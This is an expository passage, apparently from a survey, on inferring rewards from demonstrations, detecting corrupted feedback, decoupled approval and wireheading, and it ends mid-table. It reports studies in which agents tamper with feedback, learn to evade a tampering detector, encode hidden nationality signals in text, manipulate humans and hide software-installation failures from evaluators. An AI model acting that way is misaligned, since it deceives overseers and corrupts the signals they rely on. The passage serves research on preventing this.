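The better match is weak evidence, since the method has 120 adjustable numbers for each intensive-care stay and fits them to the same actions it is trying to match. The size of the change is more informative. In navigation, one hidden fact requires about the same change whether it governs one turn or two, while two independent facts require more than twice as much. In the chemotherapy simulator, z grows as the researchers hide more information. In the hospital data, adding weak predictors to the record hardly changes z, while adding all the recorded variables more than halves it.

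The remaining 5.63 is harder to interpret because nobody knows what the full hospital record leaves out. It could reflect bedside impressions that no one wrote down, or poor decisions, which the method assumes doctors don't make. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these readings depends on whether one trusts the record or the doctors. Under situational confidence, the same mismatch would count as unreliability, and we can't tell from either number which explanation is right.

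The method also requires the missing fact to vary between trips. If cables always lie across the hall and the living room, the owner goes through the bedrooms on every trip. The shared reward then accounts for this route with a higher value on bedrooms, so z stays at zero.

### Options the demonstrator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the demonstrator was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase is possible in the robot's model, so it doesn't reveal the mistake as buying an item the robot thought was unavailable would. If the shopper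 repeats the purchase every week, the robot's estimate of β will rise.

Freedman and colleagues simulated different types of mismatch between the human's real options and the ones the robot assumed, using four gridworlds with lava and a goal. The median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. They also proved that the expected regret is zero if the human would pick the same option from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse. Under those conditions, any loss from assuming too many options in one situation is offset by an equal gain from assuming too few in the reverse situation.

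The damage was greatest when the human had overlooked the best option and when the human's real set of options and the set the robot assumed each contained options missing from the other. In a separate test of a more lifelike bias, the simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, so it took a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the human had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava. In a task where reaching the goal was worth 2, the robot's policy earned 0.67 less than the policy of a robot that knew the human's real options.

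### How far a wrong behavioural model can mislead

The earlier warning that slight errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can ruin an inferred reward depends on a precise definition of robustness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes the function f, but the demonstrator actually follows g. They call f *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

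1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The reward that the learner infers is therefore close to the true one.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the inference would also be accurate if f were correct.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

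The third condition means that the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible. If the learner allows every possible reward, a Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whatever discount factor and dynamics the model assumes. In that case, a test of fit cannot detect errors in those assumptions.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is ε-robust only if the real demonstrator always acts as a Boltzmann agent would with a reward within distance ε of the true one. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, this condition fails for every ε below 0.5, however small the error. The same holds if it assumes the wrong dynamics.

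An example similar to theirs shows how this happens. Suppose the robot can go straight to its dock for a reward of 1, or go through the hall, which earns nothing on either step. The owner's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.88. Suppose also that a candidate reward gives −88 for entering the hall and 100 for going from there to the dock. With the learner's discount factor, the detour is worth −88 + 0.88 × 100 = 0, which is its true value, so this candidate predicts the owner's behaviour perfectly. With the owner's discount factor, the detour is worth −88 + 0.9 × 100 = 2, which is more than the direct route's 1. If the learner had assumed 0.899, the reward for the second step would have to exceed 1,000 for the detour to beat the direct route, but the theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards.

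Errors in the assumed dynamics work in a similar way. Suppose the floor is slippery, so the action "right" moves the robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for every rightward step averages 1 per action, and so does a reward of −1 for stepping straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If leftward steps earn the same amounts with the signs reversed, the two rewards produce the same behaviour on this floor. A learner that assumes the floor is dry, so that "right" always moves the robot straight right, would take the first reward to favour going right and the second to favour going left.

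Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. If the kitchen in the two-room flat is worth 100.01 and the bathroom 100, an owner with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the kitchen 50.2 percent of the time. Swapping the two values lowers this to 49.8 percent, so an error of less than half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

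By their measure, an error in β is harmless when the rest of the model is right, because it leaves the inferred ranking of policies unchanged. Fixing β at 3 did harm in the example with three routes because neither candidate included the cables.

Because these are worst-case results, a single problematic pair of rewards is enough to break robustness. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner could avoid some of these failures by considering fewer rewards, if it can exclude the problematic ones without excluding the true one.

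### The case for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a negative theorem. It applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the demonstrator, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. However, this demonstrator has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

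Their positive theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward parameters θ̃ relative to the true ones θ*:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the assumed action probabilities π̃ are from the real ones π*. Here it is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model of the human therefore gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward. The constant c comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity, which means roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch.

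For a wrong discount factor they also show that the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and real discount factors. In the two-room flat, with discount factors of 0.88 and 0.9, this limit is 6.7, while the actual divergence is about 0.00004. The theorem is good evidence that the error vanishes as the model improves, but it says little about how large the error is for a given flaw.

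The experiments are more informative about the size of the reward errors. In gridworlds with demonstrators who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over their movements, small errors in the demonstrator model led to small errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal play inferred the wrong landing spot. The error shrank as the researchers blended the players' actual habits into the assumed model, and they saw no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error.

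Much of the disagreement depends on which rewards the learner may consider. In each of these experiments, it had to infer a single number, such as the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. If the learner in the two-room flat assumes that the bathroom is worth 0 and infers only the kitchen's value, mistaking a discount factor of 0.9 for 0.88 leads it to infer 1.02 instead of 1. It cannot consider a reward function that gives −88 now and 100 later. The positive theorem also assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

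The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between parameters. This is only 0.0002 for the two flats worth 100.01 and 100, even though those rewards recommend opposite rooms. Skalse and Abate also object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown how often it holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

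So the optimistic results are credible for a learner with a few well-chosen unknowns, while the pessimistic ones apply fully to a learner that allows any reward. The study of pedestrians and drivers by Kim and colleagues gives the optimistic results some support, since a considerably better model of human planning changed the inferred reward very little. But two methods can agree on a reward and both be wrong. A small set of candidate rewards is also more likely to leave out what the demonstrator cares about, though it is then more likely to fit badly, which situational confidence can detect.

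*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilistic model of the demonstrator with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The method keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Its guarantees depend on the limits being correct. If a demonstrator falls short by 0.2 under the true reward but the learner has set the limit at 0.1, the method excludes the true reward. The learner gets no warning of this, because the set never becomes empty. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies any limits.

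## Checking the value of a state from other states

A test of fit compares an inferred reward with the log it came from, so it can miss evidence that is false but consistent. Detecting a false reading requires a second piece of evidence about the same state, from a source the fault does not affect.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent cannot check a state's reward from other states, because it learns the reward of a state only while it is there. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*. A robot that doubts the shower's reading of 1 can take another, but the same short circuit will affect the new reading. Exploring the rest of the flat gives it no information about the shower's reward, and exploration can be hard to induce. When Çağatan and Zhao added an entropy bonus, a standard way to make a model try more varied actions, their models settled on the same exploits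 as before. With a bonus ten times larger, the models produced incoherent text.

### Evidence from a demonstrator's choice

Suppose the owner steers the robot out of the bathroom and into the kitchen. The robot is in the bathroom when it receives this evidence, but the evidence is partly about the kitchen. If an optimal demonstrator chooses action a over action b in state s, then

Σ T(t | s, a) · V(t) ≥ Σ T(t | s, b) · V(t),

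where T(t | s, a) is the probability that a leads to state t, and V(t) is the value of t under the best policy. The reward for being in s is the same either way, so it cancels. What remains is a ranking of the states that follow. In the two-room flat, moving from the bathroom shows that the kitchen's value is at least as high as the bathroom's.

*Decoupled feedback* is evidence about one state's reward that an agent receives in a different state. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent in state s sees a randomly chosen state t and a report R̂ₛ(t) of t's reward, which is blank if s offers no evidence about t. An *observation graph* has an arrow from s to t if the agent can receive a report of t's reward while in s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow points back to itself.

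Other researchers have used similar ideas for different problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) draws arrows between state-action pairs to show what else an agent observes when it acts. Each extra observation is a genuine sample, so the graph is used to speed up learning rather than to catch errors. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) deals with missing rewards, as when a supervisor leaves the room but the task stays the same.

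### Two rooms that report on each other

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and at most one of two rooms, a bathroom and a kitchen, is corrupt. Both rooms report to the robot that the bathroom is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. For each possible pair of true rewards, the table lists the rooms that would have to be corrupt to produce these reports. The last column covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where each room reports only its own reward.

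| True reward (bathroom, kitchen) | Corrupt rooms, decoupled feedback | Corrupt rooms, ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | None | None |
| (0, 0) | Both | Kitchen |
| (1, 1) | Both | Bathroom |
| (1, 0) | Both | Both |

With decoupled feedback, (0, 1) is the only pair of rewards compatible with at most one corrupt room, so the robot knows the true rewards. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can rule out only (1, 0), which leaves three possible pairs.

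The limit on corrupt rooms is essential because without it, both rooms could be corrupt in the same way. Everitt and colleagues point out that their no-free-lunch theorem would then apply again.

### When a majority vote recovers the reward

The general result still assumes that the designers know some safe states and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Any report the agent receives in a corrupt state may now be false, whichever state the report is about, but reports received in all other states are exactly right.

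Call s a *witness* to t if the observation graph has an arrow from s to t. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state has either

- at least one safe witness, or
- more than 2q witnesses.

The proof has two cases. A report received in a safe state is true by assumption, so one such report is enough to determine the reward. If a state instead has more than 2q witnesses, at most q of them are corrupt, so more than q give the true reward. At most q can give the same false value, so the true reward is the most common value reported. With exactly 2q witnesses, q corrupt ones could agree on a false value, which would then be as common as the true one.

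The agent also has to collect the reports, and the proof shows that even random wandering will do. If D is the expected number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart, the expected time to collect everything is at most

4 · D · |A|²ᴰ · |S|³,

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For five states, two actions and D = 2, this gives 16,000 steps. The limit is very loose, and an agent that knows its way around could visit the states directly.

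In the flat with ten rooms and at most two faulty sensors, the agent that treats reward as evidence and maximises expected true reward could not rule out that the best and worst rooms had swapped readings. It can rule this out if every room's value is reported from five rooms. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the theorem's conditions, the agent's average regret shrinks to zero.

### The procedure on a five-room flat

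The theorem demands enough witnesses for every state at the outset. Everitt and colleagues remark that slightly weaker conditions suffice if the agent works out which states are corrupt and excludes them as it goes. This suggests the following procedure:

1. Draw the observation graph and mark the safe states.
2. Set q, the largest number of other states that could be corrupt.
3. Count the witnesses to each state.
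4. Settle the reward of every state that has a safe witness or more than 2q witnesses, by trusting the safe witness or taking the majority.
5. Exclude every state where a report contradicted a settled reward, and lower q by the number of states excluded.
6. Recount the witnesses and repeat until a round settles nothing new.

Suppose a flat has five rooms. At most two are corrupt, and none is known to be safe. Each row of the table shows the reports the robot receives in one room.

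| Robot's location | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Bedroom | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | – | – |
| Hall | 0.9 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Study | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Bedroom | 0.9 | 0.3 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Bathroom | 0.2 | – | – | – | 1.0 |

With q = 2, a room needs five reports of its reward, and only the kitchen has that many. Four of the five are 0.9, so the kitchen's reward is 0.9. The bathroom's report of 0.2 is therefore false, which means the bathroom is corrupt. Excluding the bathroom lowers q to 1.

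Three reports are now enough to determine a state's reward. The hall has three, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3, so its reward is 0.3 and the study, which reported 0.7, is corrupt. This lowers q to 0, so the robot can trust every remaining report. The study is therefore worth 0.6, the bedroom 0.5 and the bathroom 0.1. The bedroom's value comes only from its own report, which is sufficient now that q is 0.

A robot using ordinary reinforcement learning would have seen only the numbers on the diagonal. It would have gone to the bathroom, where the observed reward was 1.0 but the true reward was 0.1, instead of the kitchen, which was worth 0.9.

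The procedure worked here partly by luck. If the fault in the bathroom had distorted only the report about the bathroom, the vote on the kitchen would have been unanimous. The robot would have excluded nothing, q would have stayed at 2, and the procedure would have stopped with one room settled.

The robot can sometimes detect that its value of q is wrong. If it had assumed q = 1, the first round would have settled the values of both the kitchen and the hall and revealed two corrupt rooms, one more than the assumption allows. But if it assumes q = 2 and three corrupt rooms all give the kitchen a value of 0.2, the vote goes to 0.2 and the robot excludes the two sound rooms. Two exclusions are consistent with q = 2, so the robot detects no error. Rooms that share a camera or software could easily fail together like this, so they should not count as independent evidence.

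The robot must also know which room it is in. The jammed location sensor in the first flat violated this assumption, because the robot recorded its evidence under the wrong room. Everitt and colleagues leave that case unresolved, along with environments that have infinitely many states.

### Comparing sources of evidence

The same theorem gives a way to compare sources of evidence about reward. Everitt and colleagues consider four:

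| Source | Rewards the agent can learn about in a state | Are the theorem's conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | That state's only | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Demonstrations | Those of states a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories | Those of any state a story can describe | Plausibly, by having more than 2q witnesses |
| Human evaluations | Those of any state a person can assess | Plausibly, through a safe witness |

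An agent might learn what people value from stories, including news, novels and fairy tales. It can hear a story about the shower in many places, so many other states can provide evidence about the shower's value. Evaluations have the advantage that a person can carefully assess a situation after the robot has returned to the laboratory, which the designers have made safe.

Everitt and colleagues call demonstrations a "borderline case". On a grid where the agent can stay put or move one tile in four directions, a tile in the middle is within one step of five tiles, counting itself, and a corner tile is within one step of three. Even if every choice gave an exact value for each tile within one step, the corner's value could be observed from only three tiles, which is enough to tolerate at most one corrupt tile. Enlarging the grid does not help. On a grid of 10,000 tiles of which 1 percent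 may be corrupt, each tile's value would need to be observed from 201 tiles, and the corner's could still be observed from only three. Longer demonstrations carry information about more distant tiles, but it is mixed with information about every tile on the way.

These conclusions cover sensor faults, but not a biased choice of stories or a person who evaluates badly. Learning from stories can also fail in a way similar to the shower example. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state where it hears only stories about its own greatness. They conclude that agents should combine sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

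Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, also distinguish sources of information by the time they cover. Demonstrations mostly provide information about possible futures. Comparisons between past events provide information only about the past, but a learner can use them for confirmation by waiting to assign a high reward to a promising situation until evidence from a trusted situation supports it. Stories can cover the past, present and future.

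They also explain that decoupled feedback may not be enough, because an agent that anticipates how its reward estimate will change may have a reason to corrupt the evidence deliberately. The estimate would penalise this at first, but a steady supply of false evidence could eventually outweigh the penalty. Making the estimate change more slowly would reduce the risk, but it would also make it harder for people to correct the agent. In terms of the theorem, such an agent can make more states corrupt over time, so no fixed q is safe.

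### Choices give rankings, not rewards

The vote works because all true reports about a state contain the same number. Demonstrations contain no such numbers, which weakens the theorem in several ways.

Choices made in different states are often between different alternatives. In the hall, the owner may choose between the kitchen and the study, and in the bedroom between the kitchen and the bathroom. Both choices are evidence about the kitchen, but the learner can't use one to check the other, because any outcome of one is compatible with any outcome of the other. It can take a majority vote only among choices between the same alternatives, so counting arrows overstates how much it can check. Choices between different alternatives can still conflict if they form a cycle. If the owner's choices put the kitchen above the study, the study above the bathroom and the bathroom above the kitchen,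 an optimal owner cannot have made all three. At least one of the logged choices is therefore false, but the learner can't tell which from the cycle alone.

Even a successful vote only ranks the states. The ranking is the same whether the two rooms of a flat are worth 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.99, a difference that mattered once there was a staircase between them. The vote also ranks states by value rather than reward. An owner may prefer the hall to the study only because the hall leads to the kitchen, and the learner needs the right transition dynamics to recognize this.

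Boltzmann rationality brings the numbers back, because the frequencies of a demonstrator's choices then reveal the gap between action values:

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

In the two-room flat with β = 1, the owner chooses correctly 71 percent of the time. The logarithm of 0.71/0.29 is 0.9, which is the gap in value between the two options. But estimates from a limited number of choices differ by chance even when no state is corrupt, so the learner has to judge whether the estimates from two states differ by more than noise. The learner also needs the right model of the owner's behaviour. If the owner avoids the study in the mistaken belief that the floor there is wet, the estimates from every state will put the study's value too low, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

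Everitt and colleagues say they worked out the graph for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning only informally, and they leave open what exact condition would replace theirs. For demonstrations, the theorem therefore shows where to look for a cross-check but doesn't guarantee that the check will give the right answer.

### Decoupled approval

Everitt and colleagues did not test decoupled feedback in their simulations, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using agents that could tamper with their own feedback. In their set-up, a supervisor gives a number δ(s, a) for how much they approve of action a in state s, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent tries to maximise only immediate approval.

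This alone does not remove the problem. If pressing a button adds 10 to the next score, an agent that receives a score for the action it has just taken will learn to press the button. To prevent this, the agent could propose each action and wait for a score before acting, so that no action could affect its own score. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and asks for approval of the other. It learns only about the action it asked about.

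Suppose the agent works half the time and presses the button half the time, and the true approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing the button. If the agent receives scores for the actions it takes, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10. With decoupled approval, the agent has pressed the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Working then scores 6 and pressing the button scores 5, which preserves the true difference.

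The general proof concerns policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a policy π in proportion to the score times ∇log π, the direction that makes the action in question more likely. Let k be the action the agent asks about and c the amount that corruption adds. The average adjustment is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. Its second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to one. So on average, the agent learns as if there were no corruption. The error cancels out when the agent compares actions, but unlike the majority vote, this method does not reveal which states are corrupt or recover the true scores.

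The proof requires corruption to add the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. The broken sensor in the shower violates this condition because it replaces every reading with the maximum. If pressing the button fixed the score at 10, working would average 5.5 and pressing the button 5. Working would still score higher, but the difference would shrink towards zero as the agent pressed the button more often. An action that raises only its own score can reverse the order. If pressing the button added 10 only to questions about pressing the button, the button would average 5 and working only 1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and consider their own assumption too strong for many real settings.

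They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. In the main task, the agent had to collect small apples and then open a door to reach a large one. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs:

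| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
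| Direct access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling helped in both versions, and with policy gradients it brought tampering down to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with immediate approval. The results of penalizing detected tampering show that training against a test can teach an agent to evade it. The detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained to avoid the penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

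The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment did not test whether people can give accurate approval. Accurate approval may be harder to give for an action the agent asks about but does not take, because the supervisor has to imagine the result. *REALab* (2020) also notes that the blocks play a smaller part in the agent's task than people would in the real world, which makes tampering less likely.

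A later experiment shows that a separate source of feedback can lose its independence. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on immediate approval. In one task, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A model trained only on the immediate score for each step did not learn to do this.

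Farquhar and colleagues then tried a form of approval they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the quality of that decision became the score for the rewriting. The hidden signals returned, because the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary and the frozen copy responded to that tone. Although the copy was a separate system, its decision depended on text the other model had written. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

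## States whose value cannot be checked

A majority vote can expose a corrupt state only if the learner also receives evidence about that state while in another state. Everitt and colleagues built a small example where the learner receives no such evidence, and a learner that watches a human ends up staying in the corrupt state permanently. They consider this a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent settles in a state where its evidence about reward is false but favourable.

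### The misread button

There are two states, s₁ and s₂, and the human wants the robot to be in one of them. The robot can go to either state at will, or it can wait and let the human decide by pressing button 1 or button 2. If the robot waits in s₁, it stays there whichever button the human presses. If it waits in s₂, the outcome depends on the button and on a number p that the robot does not know:

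| Button pressed in s₂ | Robot moves to s₁ | Robot stays in s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 1 − p | p |
| Button 2 | 0.5 − p | 0.5 + p |

Button 1 is always the better way to reach s₁. Whenever the robot waits in s₂, it sees the human press button 2, and it considers two explanations.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State the human prefers | s₁ | s₂ |
| Is s₂ corrupt? | Yes | No |
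| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| Button the human really presses in s₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Button the robot sees | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of moving to s₁ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

The human acts sensibly under both hypotheses. Under the first, button 1 gets the robot out of s₂ half the time and button 2 never does. Under the second, button 2 keeps the robot in s₂ half the time and button 1 never does.

Suppose the robot waits in s₂ n times and moves to s₁ on k of those occasions. The likelihood of this record is

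0.5ᵏ × 0.5ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.5ⁿ

under either hypothesis, so the record cannot favour one over the other, however long it gets. (Everitt and colleagues write that both hypotheses predict a 50 percent chance of moving from s₁ to s₂. They must mean from s₂ to s₁, since the human's action takes place in s₂.) Waiting in s₁ does not help either, because the buttons have no effect there and the human has no reason to prefer one.

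The robot's choice therefore depends on its prior. If it gives corruption a prior probability of 10 percent, the posterior is also 10 percent after any number of observations. With a reward of 1 in the preferred state and 0 in the other, s₂ has an expected reward of 0.9 per step and s₁ only 0.1, so the robot goes to s₂ and stays there. If hypothesis 1 is true, it gets a reward of 0 instead of 1 at every step.

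Before this example, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was vulnerable to wireheading. Some argued that such a learner treats what it sees as evidence about reward and so has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others replied that the learner sees only the human's action, which is a function of the reward, and so is as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner. The example shows that wireheading is possible, but Everitt and colleagues note that it had to be much more elaborate than an example for ordinary reinforcement learning, so these learners may be less vulnerable in practice.

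The construction also needs a human who never makes mistakes, because a single mistake would show which hypothesis is true. Suppose the fault swaps the two buttons and the human occasionally presses the wrong one. The robot will then sometimes see button 1 in s₂. Under hypothesis 1, the human pressed button 2, and with p = 0.5 the robot is certain to stay. Under hypothesis 2, the human pressed button 1, and with p = 0 the robot is certain to leave.

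### Two objections

One objection is that the robot can do things the human cannot. The human cannot send the robot from s₁ to s₂, so the human's choices in s₁ never compare the two states. If the robot could not get there either, its false belief about s₂ would do no harm. Everitt replied that chance could take the robot to s₂, so the robot only needs to be able to force a stay once it arrives. The example depends on the human's actions in s₁ containing no information about s₂.

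I think that answers the objection as stated, but giving the robot exactly the human's controls would help in another way.

A robot that believed hypothesis 2 would press button 2 to stay in s₂, expecting this to fail half the time. If hypothesis 1 is true, it never fails. Ten successes in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand under hypothesis 2, so seeing them would lower the robot's confidence in that hypothesis from 90 percent to about 1 percent. The robot would have measured p directly, without relying on the faulty view of the human.

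The other objection is that a misread action is an odd explanation when the human might simply act badly in s₂ because of drugs or propaganda. Everitt agreed that much the same model would cover this. He preferred a sensor fault because it does not require an irrational human, and he considered misreading plausible because small changes to an image can make neural networks misclassify it. However, the two faults need different repairs, since a second camera would expose a misread button but not a human whose judgement fails in s₂.

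### What puts a state out of reach

The example is one case of a more general condition. Let d(t | s, a) be the expected number of visits to state t after action a in state s, with later visits discounted as usual and the demonstrator following the same policy afterwards. The difference in value between two actions is then

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ R(t) · [d(t | s, a) − d(t | s, b)],

where the sum runs over all states t. If a choice does not affect how often the demonstrator ends up in t, the bracket is zero and the reward of t drops out. Suppose the power in the flat fails at random, whatever the owner does. The owner may hate the dark, but no choice made with the lights on will show it.

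If the owner can end a power cut by resetting a fuse, there is some evidence about the value of being in a power cut, but all of it comes from during the power cut. Similarly, the human can leave s₂ but cannot choose to enter or avoid it, so the only evidence about its value comes from s₂ itself. The majority vote therefore has no evidence from other states to compare it with, even though the learner is using demonstrations rather than a reward signal.

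Extra sources don't help if they share a fault, as in the five-room flat. Everitt has pointed out that a learner could require several sources for a reward estimate before relying on it, but that this rule would fail if s₂ were replaced with a cluster of corrupt states that gave matching estimates. The matching estimates may even make the learner more confident. Suppose three states all indicate that the human wants to be in the cluster, and the learner assigns each an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. Three correct readings have a prior probability of 0.729 and three false ones 0.001, so the odds against corruption are 729 to 1. If all three states depend on one camera, the odds should be only 9 to 1, as for a single state.

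### When the robot can change what the human wants

A robot's own actions can also make the evidence unreliable. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the human knows their own values and acts on them. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a robot that can manipulate the human with its first action, for example by deceiving or drugging them. If it does, the human then pursues the reward R₁ instead of R₀.

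To treat the manipulated behaviour as irrational and keep R₀ as the true reward, the robot would need extra assumptions about what counts as manipulation, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that reward and irrationality cannot be separated by behaviour alone. The problem would not arise if the robot could already recognise all its manipulative actions.

Alternatively, the robot could infer a single reward that equals R₁ after the manipulative action and R₀ otherwise. This fits everything the human does, and formally the robot is only learning about a fixed preference, but in practice it chooses which reward it will have to satisfy. If it can earn 5 under R₀ and 9 under R₁, it will manipulate the human. If R₀ is doubled, it can earn 10 without manipulation and will leave the human alone. But doubling R₀ does not change which behaviour is optimal afterwards, whether or not the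 robot has manipulated the human, so the human's actions cannot show which scale is right.

Researchers disagree more about whether a learner would seek out manipulation. Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a learner that models people as rational could force a human to confirm whichever reward is easiest to satisfy. In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor objected that a proper Bayesian learner would have no incentive to do this, because it treats the human's values as fixed before it acts and so cannot expect its actions to change them.

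Taylor gave an example. A learner thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a human likes heroin, which would make giving it worth 5, and a 60 percent chance that the human dislikes it, which would make it worth −5. It also assumes that people report their preferences correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. The expected value of giving heroin is

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1,

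so the learner does not give it. It also expects to learn just as much by asking without giving the drug.

This shows that the learner has no incentive to produce false evidence, but not that it can recognise false evidence. If someone else injects the human with heroin and the human then asks for more, the learner's probability that the human likes heroin rises from 40 to 73 percent. Taylor accepted that a learner would draw the wrong conclusion after the manipulation.

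Armstrong answered that the learner might correctly predict the request for more heroin and attribute it to a preference for heroin *when forced to take it*. Christiano and Taylor's objection seems right for a learner with one consistent model and fixed values. But the preference Armstrong describes is hard to rule out from what people do after an injection, because those choices compare only the options that remain. They don't show whether the person would rather not have had the injection. To learn that, the learner needs choices made beforehand, such as a refusal, and it must not treat the refusal as a mistake.

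### When the human cannot see what happened

The human may also have stable values and good judgement but lack information. If the robot sweeps dust under a rug, an owner who sees a clean floor does not know that the robot is in a bad state, and so has no reason to steer it away. Carefully evaluating the robot in a safe laboratory will not help unless someone checks under the rug.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of behaviours and a learner fits a reward to their choices. In the paper's model, the human sees only part of each behaviour, forms a belief about the rest and compares the expected rewards. A learner that assumes the human saw everything will infer how good each behaviour looks to the human rather than how good it is.

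In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a successful installation is worth 5, a failed one −4 and not trying 1, and that half of all attempts fail. Trying is then worth 0.5 on average, so the assistant should not try. But when the log contains no message about the program, the human thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant didn't try and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure. The human therefore values such a log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5.

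| Policy | Average true reward | Average reward as it looks to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Do not try | 1 | 0.5 |
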